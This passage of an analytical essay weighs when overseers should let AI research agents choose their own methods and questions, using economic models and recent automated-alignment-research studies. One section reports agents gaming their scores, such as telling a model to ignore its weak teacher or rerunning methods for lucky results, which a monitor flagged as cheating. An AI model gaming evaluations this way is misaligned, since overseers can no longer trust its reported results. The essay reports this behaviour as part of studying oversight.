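Even if the whole effect is real, nobody can say how much of it comes from the freedom to choose a direction. HHMI's appointees received freedom, time and tolerance of failure together, along with extra money and prestige, and each probably makes the others more useful. A scientist who can study anything but faces a strict review in two years has good reason to choose something safe. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". A scientist with ten secure years and a fixed question can risk failure but cannot move to a better problem when she finds one.

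### Why free scientists start and firms finish

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, conclude that academics who choose their own work should do the early stages of research, and firms that direct their scientists should do the later ones. Their conclusion depends on wages.

In one model, a product such as a drug is worth V if every stage of research succeeds and nothing otherwise. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical line of work, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does nothing for the product. He prefers the practical line with probability α, which again measures congruence.

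A university promises to let the scientist choose his line of research and pays him a basic wage, R. A firm cannot make that promise, because once it has hired him it will always want to impose the practical line, and it can do so by buying equipment that suits no other work. The scientist dislikes being made to do work he would not have chosen, and z is the extra pay that would make up for it. At a firm he faces such work with probability 1 − α, so the firm has to offer him R + (1 − α)z.

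At the last stage, the expected payoffs from hiring one scientist are

α·p·V − R with freedom

p·V − R − (1 − α)·z with direction

Direction is better when (1 − α)pV is greater than (1 − α)z, which simplifies to

pV > z

Congruence no longer matters, because directing the scientist only makes a difference when he would have chosen the alternative, and those are also the only cases in which he needs compensation.

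At an earlier stage, success brings only the chance to attempt the next one, so V is replaced by the value of reaching that next stage. This value is smaller the further the product is from completion, so the gain from direction is smaller too, while z stays the same. Freedom is therefore better early on if the project is long enough, and it is never best to move the research from a firm back to a university.

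Suppose a project has three stages, V is 64, p and α are both 0.5, and R is 1. The table gives the payoff at each stage, assuming the best arrangement is used at every later stage. In the middle columns, z is 10, so a directed scientist costs 6. In the last two columns, the scientist does not mind being directed and costs 1 whether or not he is.

| Stage | Freedom, z = 10 | Direction, z = 10 | Freedom, z = 0 | Direction, z = 0 |
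|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | −2.5 | 2.6 | 6.25 |
| Second | 5.5 | 7 | 6.75 | 14.5 |
| Third | 15 | 26 | 15 | 31 |

If scientists demand extra pay to accept direction, a firm would lose money on the first stage, so the project has to start in a university. Directing the scientists is better at every stage if they don't demand extra pay.

There is some evidence that scientists accept lower salaries in exchange for freedom. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Scott Stern of new biology PhDs who held several job offers. By comparing offers made to the same person, Stern could rule out differences in ability, and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. Scientists may value freedom even more than this, because those who would refuse directed work at any salary do not apply for it.

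Moving a project to a firm too early can also make it less likely to succeed. Aghion and colleagues give an example with eight stages, in which academic labour is free and a stage is more likely to succeed when more scientists work on it. The product succeeds 7.8% of the time if the first three stages are academic, but only 4.4% of the time if just the first stage is, because scientists are too expensive for the firm to hire many for the second and third stages.

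An AI system does not ask for higher pay when someone else chooses its research question, so z is zero in this model. An overseer who knows which line is practical should then direct the work at every stage. The main argument for academic freedom in early research therefore does not apply to AI.

Aghion and colleagues add that freedom has another advantage because the alternative line sometimes leads to a discovery that starts new projects. As suggestive evidence, they cite a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its core business as it grew. But firms in the model ignore such discoveries because the new projects would be unprofitable at a firm's higher wages. If directing an AI costs no more than leaving it free, an overseer who can see that a detour is promising will order it. With AI, this argument for freedom therefore holds only if the overseer would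 fail to recognise good detours or would not value them.

The overseer's own time may still justify leaving early work alone. Suppose that directing an AI costs her s at each stage, whether or not it would have chosen the right line by itself. Direction is then worth the trouble at the last stage only if

(1 − α)·p·V > s

and at earlier stages V is again replaced by the smaller value of reaching the next one. If s is 5, the payoffs are exactly those in the middle columns of the table, and the first stage is better left to the agent. This time congruence matters, because she pays s even when she and the agent agree. She should interfere least in early work by a well-aligned agent.

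Aghion and colleagues reach a similar result for firms whose managers must spend effort to find out which line of research is practical. Managers gain more from knowing this as the product nears completion, so they leave scientists alone at first and control them more later. Aghion and colleagues also mention that 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on research they choose themselves.

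A firm that relaxes control in this way still has to pay its scientists for the risk that it will take control back, because they accept a salary before they know how often a manager will interfere. The head of the flood laboratory would not have to compensate her research agent for that risk or promise in advance not to interfere. She could let it explore satellite readings of soil moisture without supervision while the idea is uncertain and costs little to pursue, then take over the choice of questions once a usable warning system is close.

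### When the subordinate is an AI

The tendency to hold on to authority probably carries over to AI, because it comes from the overseer rather than the subordinate. The results of Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people keep authority because they want to rely on their own judgement, and a director can want that whether a proposal comes from a hydrologist or a program. If people mainly wanted power over others, the tendency might be weaker with a machine as the subordinate. The experiments used human subordinates, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

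In the study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, people usually adopted the option that their AI agent favoured. This can be consistent with wanting control, because an overseer can insist on having the last word and then use it to agree. The agent would then be delayed while it waits for her signature, and she would get little of the benefit of control. A director who signs forty proposals after investigating two is in this position. She could borrow the first step of Bartling and colleagues' experiment and write down, before the agent starts, how good its choices would have to be for her to stop approving them one by one. If the agent later meets that standard and she still wants to sign everything, her reluctance probably has little to do with the quality of its proposals.

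The human results are much weaker evidence of how an AI will respond to control. In the earlier example with an α of 0.8, control became worse than delegation once it lowered the agent's effort by about 6%. At an α of 0.83, the students' effort was 55% lower without authority when β was high, and 73% lower when β was low. The costs and payoffs differ between the two cases, but drops of that size leave little doubt that taking authority from a person can lead to large losses. The students' effort fell partly because of motives such as regret, which a research agent may not have, so these results can't replace a measurement on AI.

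Another difference is that a scientist's job may depend on renewing her grant, so the threat of losing it can push her towards safe questions. A research agent has no job to lose, but its developers might make it similarly cautious by training it only on studies that succeed quickly. Even without that training, the director could cause the same problem by cutting off computing time for every line of work whose first result is disappointing. She can avoid this by guaranteeing enough computing time for several attempts, while still choosing the question herself.

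Experiments with AI could also separate the effects of the things that HHMI gave its scientists all at once. An overseer could run copies of the same agent in the same area of research, letting half choose their own questions and assigning questions to the rest. Within each half, some copies would have to show results after 200 hours and others after 2,000. No funder could do this with scientists, because they differ from one another and each has only one career.

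## Whether an AI does worse research when a human sets the direction

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer has no reason to delegate to an AI that works equally hard whoever decides. But instructions can change how an AI works without changing how hard it works. Three habits could help a research agent the way initiative helps a scientist: trying many different ideas, following up surprising results, and running a small test of an idea before using much computing time on it.

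Human direction could weaken these habits by reducing either the agent's effort or its flexibility. The agent makes less effort if it expects the overseer to reject what it finds and so searches less. It has less flexibility if it searches just as much but its instructions keep it from acting on what it learns. Suppose the director of the flood laboratory tells her agent to improve warnings with satellite readings of soil moisture, and the same images also show the width of each river, which predicts floods better. An agent that makes less effort may never notice this, while one with too little flexibility notices but continues with soil moisture because that was the assignment.

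Either way, the laboratory misses the better study, but the remedies differ. If the problem is lost effort, that would be a reason for the director to delegate the decision and not take it back. If the problem is lost flexibility, she can loosen her instructions and still keep the right to overrule the agent.

### Nine agents with directions and nine without

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared a team of AI agents that had starting directions with a team that had none. Both teams worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This task stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

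Each team consisted of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum and could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. In the directed team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives two examples. One agent was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. The agents worked out everything else themselves.

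The directed team reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The undirected team scored almost three times as high as the two researchers but far below the directed team.

Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the undirected agents' ideas narrowed. They sorted every idea into one of eleven families and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, while the directed agents stayed spread out. A little human direction seems to have widened the search, and it took no decisions away from the agents. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) also found narrowing, with AI-generated ideas covering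 7.5% less ground than human papers in the same research areas.

The comparison used only one team of each kind, and the agents in a team read each other's findings, so it amounts to far fewer than eighteen independent trials. Unlimited scoring also let the agents use the test data to guide their search, which probably inflated the 0.97. The best method carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse.

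Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one idea, and they suspect their way of drawing out the model's own judgements was too simple. They also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

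The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. A supervisor who had ruled out those directions in advance would have missed these results.

### What fixed workflows and ready-made ideas cost

While building the system, Wen and colleagues also tried giving the agents a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a quick test, training in full, analysing the results and repeating. The agents did better without it. Under the workflow, an agent whose idea rested on an unchecked assumption still went on to planning and a full training run. Agents without a workflow tested the assumption with a small experiment first, and ran full training only if it held. The workflow wasted computing time but didn't make the agents try less hard, so the problem looks like a loss of flexibility.

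Agents that had to commit to specific ideas in advance also did much worse. Claude had written these ideas, so the result is only weak evidence about human ideas. A large share of them involved self-training, and many that sounded well founded did not work. The agents had to keep using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have moved it elsewhere.

Choosing the next idea by score alone caused a different problem. When unstable training makes an idea score badly, a rule that uses only the score may abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training logs can instead find the fault, correct a setting and try again. All these findings come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

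Agents also may not change course even when they are free to. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of agents improving a search system for telecom support tickets, the agents favoured small local improvements over larger design changes. The study had no controlled comparison with human researchers, and newer agents may behave differently, according to the paper.

### Thirty runs that began with a human idea

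A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents complete proposals by human experts. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten faults in small language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). Each team looked for training methods that would reduce one fault without damaging the model's general abilities.

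Three to five tests measured each fault. Each test scored a method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. These scores were averaged so that a method got zero overall if it failed to improve on even one test. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and each team worked until it stopped making progress, for up to 48 hours.

Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the ten, and had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues then ran 30 teams that each started from one of these ideas and 30 that chose their own direction, on the same faults and models. The two groups did about equally well. The pooled result is more informative than the results for single faults, because there were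 seven pairs of runs on jailbreaks but only one on power seeking.

Chen and colleagues also tested the human ideas without any further work by agents. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

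The comparison of the 60 runs depends on what the agents could do with the human idea. The instructions, which appear in full in the web version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, told them to:

1. implement the idea faithfully and measure it;
2. improve on it;
3. bring in other ideas freely, and abandon the human one if a different mechanism clearly won after a fair trial.

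The briefing called the human idea "the thing to beat, not a cage". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the researcher made a suggestion and the agents had formal authority over the method. That freedom mattered because on three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, so teams that started from those ideas had to repair or replace them before they could score.

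The experiment shows that a suggestion does little good or harm when agents are free to drop it, but not what would happen if they had to follow it. Chen and colleagues point out that it also doesn't test whether human ideas help, because both groups read the same survey of published methods.

A smaller experiment on jailbreaks tested whether five ideas are better than one. Seven teams had no human idea, seven shared one idea among all five agents, and seven gave each agent a different idea. Chen and colleagues measured the spread of methods in bits, where 0 means all recent methods belong to one family and 3 means they are spread evenly over all eight. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 92% of methods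 coming from one family and the rest from a second. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but by less than the margin of error.

### Effort without flexibility

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on sycophancy that separates effort from flexibility. An unrestricted team closed 26.4% of the gap. A team limited to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, closed only 4.5%, even though it could construct those examples freely. That team proposed more methods than any other and still came last, so a lack of effort cannot explain its result. Another team, which could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a version of itself, closed 18.7%.

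Each restriction had only one run, but the gap between 26.4% and 4.5% is large. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a badly chosen restriction has the same effect as a sharp fall in the agent's effort, because it lowers the chance of finding a project worth doing. But the agent's effort has not actually fallen, and more computing time is unlikely to help much.

Restricting an AI's methods does not always worsen its results this much. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. To keep the work fast, Chen and colleagues let it create training data but not propose new training methods. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. No unrestricted agent attempted the same task, so the restriction may still have worsened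 the result.

The closest thing to a test of overruling is a pair of runs in which a second AI model rejected any proposal it found too predictable. Agents could resubmit without limit, but each rejection used up one round of work. The winning methods were more novel, and they scored better than an unrestricted team's methods on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking. In a separate audit that used simulated conversations with each trained model, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Frequent rejection did not make the agents' search less productive, though two runs are a small sample.

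A direct test would give two groups of identical agents the same problem and tell only one group that a reviewer will replace most of its choices. If the warned agents examined fewer options than the others before making their first proposal, their behavior would resemble a human loss of initiative. Reviewers would have to wait until after the first proposals to intervene, because an actual rejection changes what an agent can do as well as what it expects.

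### Why the two studies disagree

Starting directions seemed to help a great deal in Wen and colleagues' study but hardly at all in Chen and colleagues' study. The experiments differed in several ways, any of which could explain the different results.

One difference is how the directions affected the variety of ideas within a team. Wen and colleagues gave every agent a different starting point. In the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, all five agents received the same idea, which could hardly widen their search. In the jailbreak experiment, five different ideas widened the search, but only briefly. Vague directions may keep agents working on different ideas for longer, since an agent can try many things within a topic like interpretability before exhausting it, whereas it can test a finished proposal and move on.

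The self-directed teams in the later study also had a lot of help from four AI "librarians", which compiled a survey of earlier methods before each run, with enough detail to reproduce them. In one sycophancy test without internet access, a team with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and a team without it closed 20.7%. Chen and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive, because repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more.

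The later agents used a newer model, which may need less guidance, and variety may have helped less on their tasks. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. If one family of methods works best, keeping agents away from it gains little.

Chance may also explain some of the gap between the two earlier teams, given how much identical teams differed in the later study. The study by Chen and colleagues, with 60 runs in its main comparison, is better evidence on its own question of whether one specific, optional idea improves the result. An overseer who runs several agents risks little by giving each a different, loosely worded starting point. Dictating the method is riskier, unless she has good evidence that it is the right one.

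### People still chose the question and the score

In both studies, people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents working on weak-to-strong supervision could not switch to a problem they considered more important, and an agent assigned to sycophancy could not switch to deception. The experiments are therefore relevant to authority over method, but they provide no evidence on whether an AI does better or worse when a human chooses the question.

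Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of work, in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They limit their conclusions to faults that public tests or automated audits can measure, and say the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas.

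The choice of score can determine whether the research is useful. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same weakness, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training.

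Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. In the earlier study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the weak teacher. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. In the later study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. Most were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. A human who lets an agent choose the method should therefore take more care in choosing the question and the measure of success.

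### Newer experiments on human guidance

Other recent experiments vary how often people intervene, or whose preferences guide the agents. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI research system on ten machine-learning topics with seven levels of human involvement. People had set the research question for every topic. The system's papers received a quality score from 1 to 10, with 5 counting as acceptance.

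| Human involvement | Valid papers, out of 10 | Mean quality | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Literature, hypotheses and experiment design only | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Analysis, draft and final check only | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six chosen points, early and late | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| End of every phase | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Approval of every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

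Human guidance on hypotheses and design, the kind closest to setting a direction, hardly improved quality by itself. Having a human approve every stage produced better papers than leaving the system alone, but much worse ones than having a human intervene at six well-chosen points. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise without information. The numbers are small, and the averages leave out runs that produced no valid paper.

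In one case, the unsupervised system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model, found that all eight gave identical results with no bias, and wrote the paper without investigating this suspicious result. In the guided run, a person asked it to check whether the methods produced different outcomes, and the resulting paper reported real differences between them.

*PaperClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern with less evidence. A human-guided run and an unguided run, on different topics, both scored 7.0. Another unguided run stalled before producing any results and scored 3.0. The paper concludes that human guidance mainly helps the weakest runs.

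Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tested the influence of one researcher's taste, or sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. They stored the researcher's preferences in a program that one group of agents consulted whenever they had to choose a direction. Both this group and a second group without the program worked on a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid obstacles.

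Neither group clearly scored better. The best trained controller came from the group without the program. After following up two failures, its agents found that the expert they were imitating never stepped sideways, so they changed the demonstrations and raised the success score from 78.72 to 90.96. The group with the program got the highest score overall, 92.43, by adding a safety filter to an already trained controller. It tried this kind of adjustment in five experiments, while the other group never tried it.

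Human taste therefore changed what the agents looked at without clearly changing how well they did. Part of that shift came from the study's design, since the stored preferences listed such adjustments as one of four things to explore. A different researcher ran each group, so Zhang and colleagues cannot separate the program's influence from the operator's. Both groups also worked under rules that already reflected the first researcher's taste.

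There still seem to be no experiments that vary who chooses the research question. All five runs of Fujimura's self-directed agent produced finished papers, but no comparison group received questions from people. Fujimura thinks the system is weakest at choosing a question that matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by contrast, human experts supplied the research questions and judged the answers. *rTaste* (2026) gives agents a published paper and lets them decide what to test next. It notes that the benchmarks it reviews give agents the problem.

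### Taste or diversity

A common argument for human direction is that AI systems lack research taste. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste means choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". An elegant idea, such as estimating the probability that each training label is correct, may do worse than simple self-distillation. Anthropic adds that by running many cheap experiments, agents might find what a researcher with excellent taste would find directly.

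To see when this could work, suppose that an idea chosen without much taste succeeds 2% of the time, one chosen with good taste succeeds 10% of the time, and the attempts are independent.

| Number of attempts | At least one success, little taste | At least one success, good taste |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |
| 150 | 95% | almost 100% |

Taste hardly matters with 150 attempts, which is roughly what a team in the later Anthropic study had. It matters a good deal for the flood laboratory, whose 100,000 processor hours allow only 50 studies of 2,000 hours each. Diversity keeps the attempts independent, which is important because 150 variations on one bad idea may amount to a single attempt. The argument also depends on a reliable score, because without one nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

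The evidence for diversity is mixed. Across the ten faults, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely agents explored and how well they scored. Runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, when the search was slightly more varied, but early gains are usually the easiest, so the variety may not have caused them. Chen and colleagues also propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed, because some faults may appear only after days of work and need many long runs to study. Such predictions would give the AI some research taste to rely on when running many experiments is impractical.

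Agents seem to need better taste in methods. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with research that human communities later published. The proposals shared many broad directions with the human research but few concrete approaches, and those that departed from it tended to be weaker. This is compatible with the Anthropic results, because those agents could try a weak method, see its score and move on. Judging ideas on paper is also unreliable. *rTaste* cites a study in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, and a follow-up in which the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

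Taste can also make research more diverse. Du and Chung instruct each of their agents to adopt a distinct research taste, inspired by a leading scientist in the field, and to keep it after a failed experiment. Their example is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for years before they became widely accepted. A field explores more when each of its researchers persists with a different idea.

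Neither Anthropic study separates the two explanations. Wen and colleagues compared a team given different directions with a team given none, so the directed team had both more variety and some human judgement about where to start. A better test would give some teams directions chosen by experts and others equally varied directions drawn at random from a long list. If the experts' directions did better, taste would be adding something beyond variety. Researchers should repeat the comparison with 5, 50 and 150 experiments per team, because taste ought to matter most when teams have few attempts. They should score the results on data that no agent has used.

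Such a test would still concern methods. Comparing questions is harder, because a study of small rivers and a study of large ones can't be scored on the same scale. In the experiment suggested earlier, where only half the copies of an agent choose their own questions, every study would have to get the same computing time. The overseer would then judge how useful each study was to her without knowing who had chosen its question.

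## How far an AI's own choice of problems departs from what the overseer wants

The students in Zurich could calculate α, the measure of congruence, because they knew what each player's favourite card would pay. A laboratory director doesn't know the equivalent payoffs, so she has to estimate α for her research agent. Knowing why the agent's choices might depart from her aims would help her choose a remedy. She may not have written down everything she wants. The agent may favour problems with plenty of data and answers that are easy to score. It may also have goals of its own, which would be the hardest cause to detect.

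### Aims that no instruction covers

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in every case that may arise, as with the contracts in Aghion and Tirole's model. Instructions to a research agent are incomplete too. If the head of the flood laboratory asks for earlier warnings on small rivers with few gauges, she still leaves a lot open, including whether an extra hour of warning for 200 people is worth more than ten extra minutes for 5,000. She may not know until a study forces her to decide.

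Her aims may also change as results come in. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of the search for solid materials to carry the charge inside batteries. Such a material should conduct well, be stable and be easy to manufacture, but researchers change how much weight they give each property as they learn more, so a score fixed at the start goes out of date. An agent could in principle notice this and ask, but Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence 68% of the time.

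When part of an aim is missing, an agent may fill the gap from whatever else its instructions contain. Fujimura saw signs of this in 13 development runs that preceded the self-directed agent's five finished runs. In each run, the agent listed candidate questions and chose one to study. The table covers six consecutive runs and leaves out candidates on mathematics and on tools for AI agents.

| Run | Model | Research area in the instructions | Questions on AI behaviour or research practice | On computer systems | On social problems | All questions |
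|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | 16 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 15 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 8 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same | 4 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 9 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science, for people in the field to read | 0 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same | 3 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | Any field, with a hint about social problems and open data | 0 | 0 | 14 | 15 |

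In run 10, seven of the agent's fifteen questions concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions had imposed limits of this kind on the run itself, and the agent seems to have taken its research topics from its own working conditions, though nobody had asked it to. Before run 11, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a one-sentence hint. The agent's chosen study then moved from caching computer workflows to monitoring industrial chemicals in drinking water.

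Fujimura acknowledges that these are observations, not controlled comparisons. Several things usually changed at once. For example, the version used for run 11 also named new readers and told the agent not to base its topics on the limits of the run. Fujimura sorted the questions into categories, and most versions had only one run. The model may also matter a lot. In the table, questions about AI and research practice fell from 15 of 18 in run 7 to 4 of 15 in run 8, when the model changed but the description of the area stayed the same.

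Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest shift. Runs 9 and 10 had almost the same area and selection procedure, and seven questions from one closely matched questions from the other, although neither run had access to the other's list. None of run 11's questions matched any of theirs. To isolate the effect of a sentence, someone would have to run one model many times with two sets of instructions that differ only in that sentence.

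Until then, a director should assume that α depends on both the model and its instructions. An estimate made in March is weak evidence of α for the same model with new instructions in June.

### The pull of open data and easy scores

After the development runs, Fujimura stopped changing the instructions and ran the agent five times on new technology applied to social problems. One of the five was a pilot that Fujimura decided to count after seeing three of the later results. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, including health, energy and cultural heritage, but the five studies it chose were much less varied. Four of them used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of a year's satellite images, and two of those four relied on the same inventory of American wetlands.

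Fujimura's procedure caused some of this narrowing, because it required a recent technology with public outputs and public data for checking the answers. One run dropped its second-best question, about detecting faint bird calls, because the agent could not access the model it needed. Another AI model criticised the top five questions in each run and often improved the comparisons or measurements, but it never changed which question the agent chose.

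The studies also measured what was convenient. One tested how well a method recovered small wetlands marked in the inventory, which is easier to score than whether the map is complete or the wetlands are healthy. Bisht and colleagues call this habit the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and then treat everything else as unimportant. In the flood laboratory, an agent with this habit would prefer the well-measured rivers, where it can score a forecast within minutes.

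*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* looks for such patterns on a much larger scale. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five language models. Each idea started from five published papers, and most of the designs could search for more. They then used a program to place every idea and paper in a space where similar texts lie close together, to measure the distances between them.

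| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Human comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 | Starting papers |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing a starting paper |
| Coverage of the field's most common keywords a year later | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing a starting paper |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers citing a starting paper |

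Only 10.5% of the AI ideas posed a question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. Research agents seem much more likely to propose new methods than new questions. Tang and Yang give no matching figure for human papers, so it is hard to know how low 10.5% is.

Some of the other gaps may come from the way the study measured them. A later paper counted if it cited even one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, so it could be about something quite different. The citation scores are also not directly comparable, because each human paper received its own score, while each AI idea received the average score of the 20 human papers most similar to it. Among human papers, that average was only weakly related to a paper's own score (a correlation of 0.155). Four of the five language models were fairly small. Ideas from the fifth, GPT-5.4, matched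 human papers on the citation measure, though they were more similar to one another than those of any other model.

In a newer study, *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues followed 936 agents in 35 laboratories for twelve weeks as they carried out research as well as proposing it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier (2026) gives the underlying figures in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. AI judges compared 202 agent studies with 202 similar human preprints on a ten-point scale, without being told who wrote them. The agents scored 2.01 points higher on rigour, 0.39 lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance. Their overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured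 process for replicating results, and the other 34 did no better than the human researchers.

The agents did much worse in a comparison on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves. However, all the human papers had been accepted by leading conferences, where reviewers look for novelty, while the agent studies had passed no such filter. This may partly explain why the gap is so much wider here than among the preprints. People set the research topics in all 35 laboratories, so the study covers only the choice of question within an area.

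Human scientists who use AI may feel a similar pull. In a study of 41.3 million research papers by Hao and colleagues (2026), reported by Bisht and colleagues, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, warns that AI tools need large data sets, so important questions without much data may be left behind. Hao and colleagues studied people who choose their own tools and topics, and scientists who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The study does not estimate α for an agent, but it suggests that a director who works with AI every day should check whether her own aims are drifting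 towards the well-measured rivers. If they are, the agent will seem more congruent than it is.

Asking a second AI system is unlikely to correct the problem, because different models often propose similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models the text of about 100 papers and asked for new hypotheses. On the materials papers, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten answers from ten different models contained only 3.6.

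None of these studies measures α, because they compare AI research with human research in general, not with what a particular overseer wants. A director who wants twenty studies of small rivers loses nothing from a narrow search, as long as the agent focuses on small rivers. The evidence is more useful as a warning about which way an agent's choices are likely to lean.

### Whether choosing a problem is a different kind of task

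Bisht and colleagues believe that better models alone will not fix this. They call problem selection "categorically different from problem solving" because it combines theoretical importance, practical difficulty, the needs of a field and the resources available in ways that nobody can fully specify. In their battery example, an AI system can design materials to meet almost any target, but people decide, before it runs, whether conductivity or ease of manufacture is now the bottleneck. More tools and more rounds of self-criticism therefore come too late to help. They note that even AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that scientists had stated formally fifty years earlier.

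They limit the argument to the natural sciences, where a test may take months and its result needs interpretation. They accept that AI can be more autonomous in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. Mathematics was also the only one of Tang and Yang's twelve fields in which AI ideas were not more similar to one another than human papers were.

An AI system might not need a complete specification of a good problem to learn to choose one. People learn without one, mostly by watching others choose and hearing their own proposals criticised, and an AI system might learn from examples in the same way. Bisht and colleagues recommend training AI on public reviews of papers and research proposals, which would make little sense if AI could not learn this kind of judgement. Their position is therefore more about how developers train today's systems than about what AI can ever do.

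Some evidence supports this reply. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas based on the scientists' own papers. A small model trained on these ratings predicted the scientists' judgements up to 27% better than the leading models did. Models trained to reason before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than older ones, which tended to repeat one another. But no model proposed a null hypothesis (that something has no effect) without prompting, while the scientists did so more freely. That could matter to the flood laboratory, which would save a lot of money if it learned that soil moisture readings add nothing.

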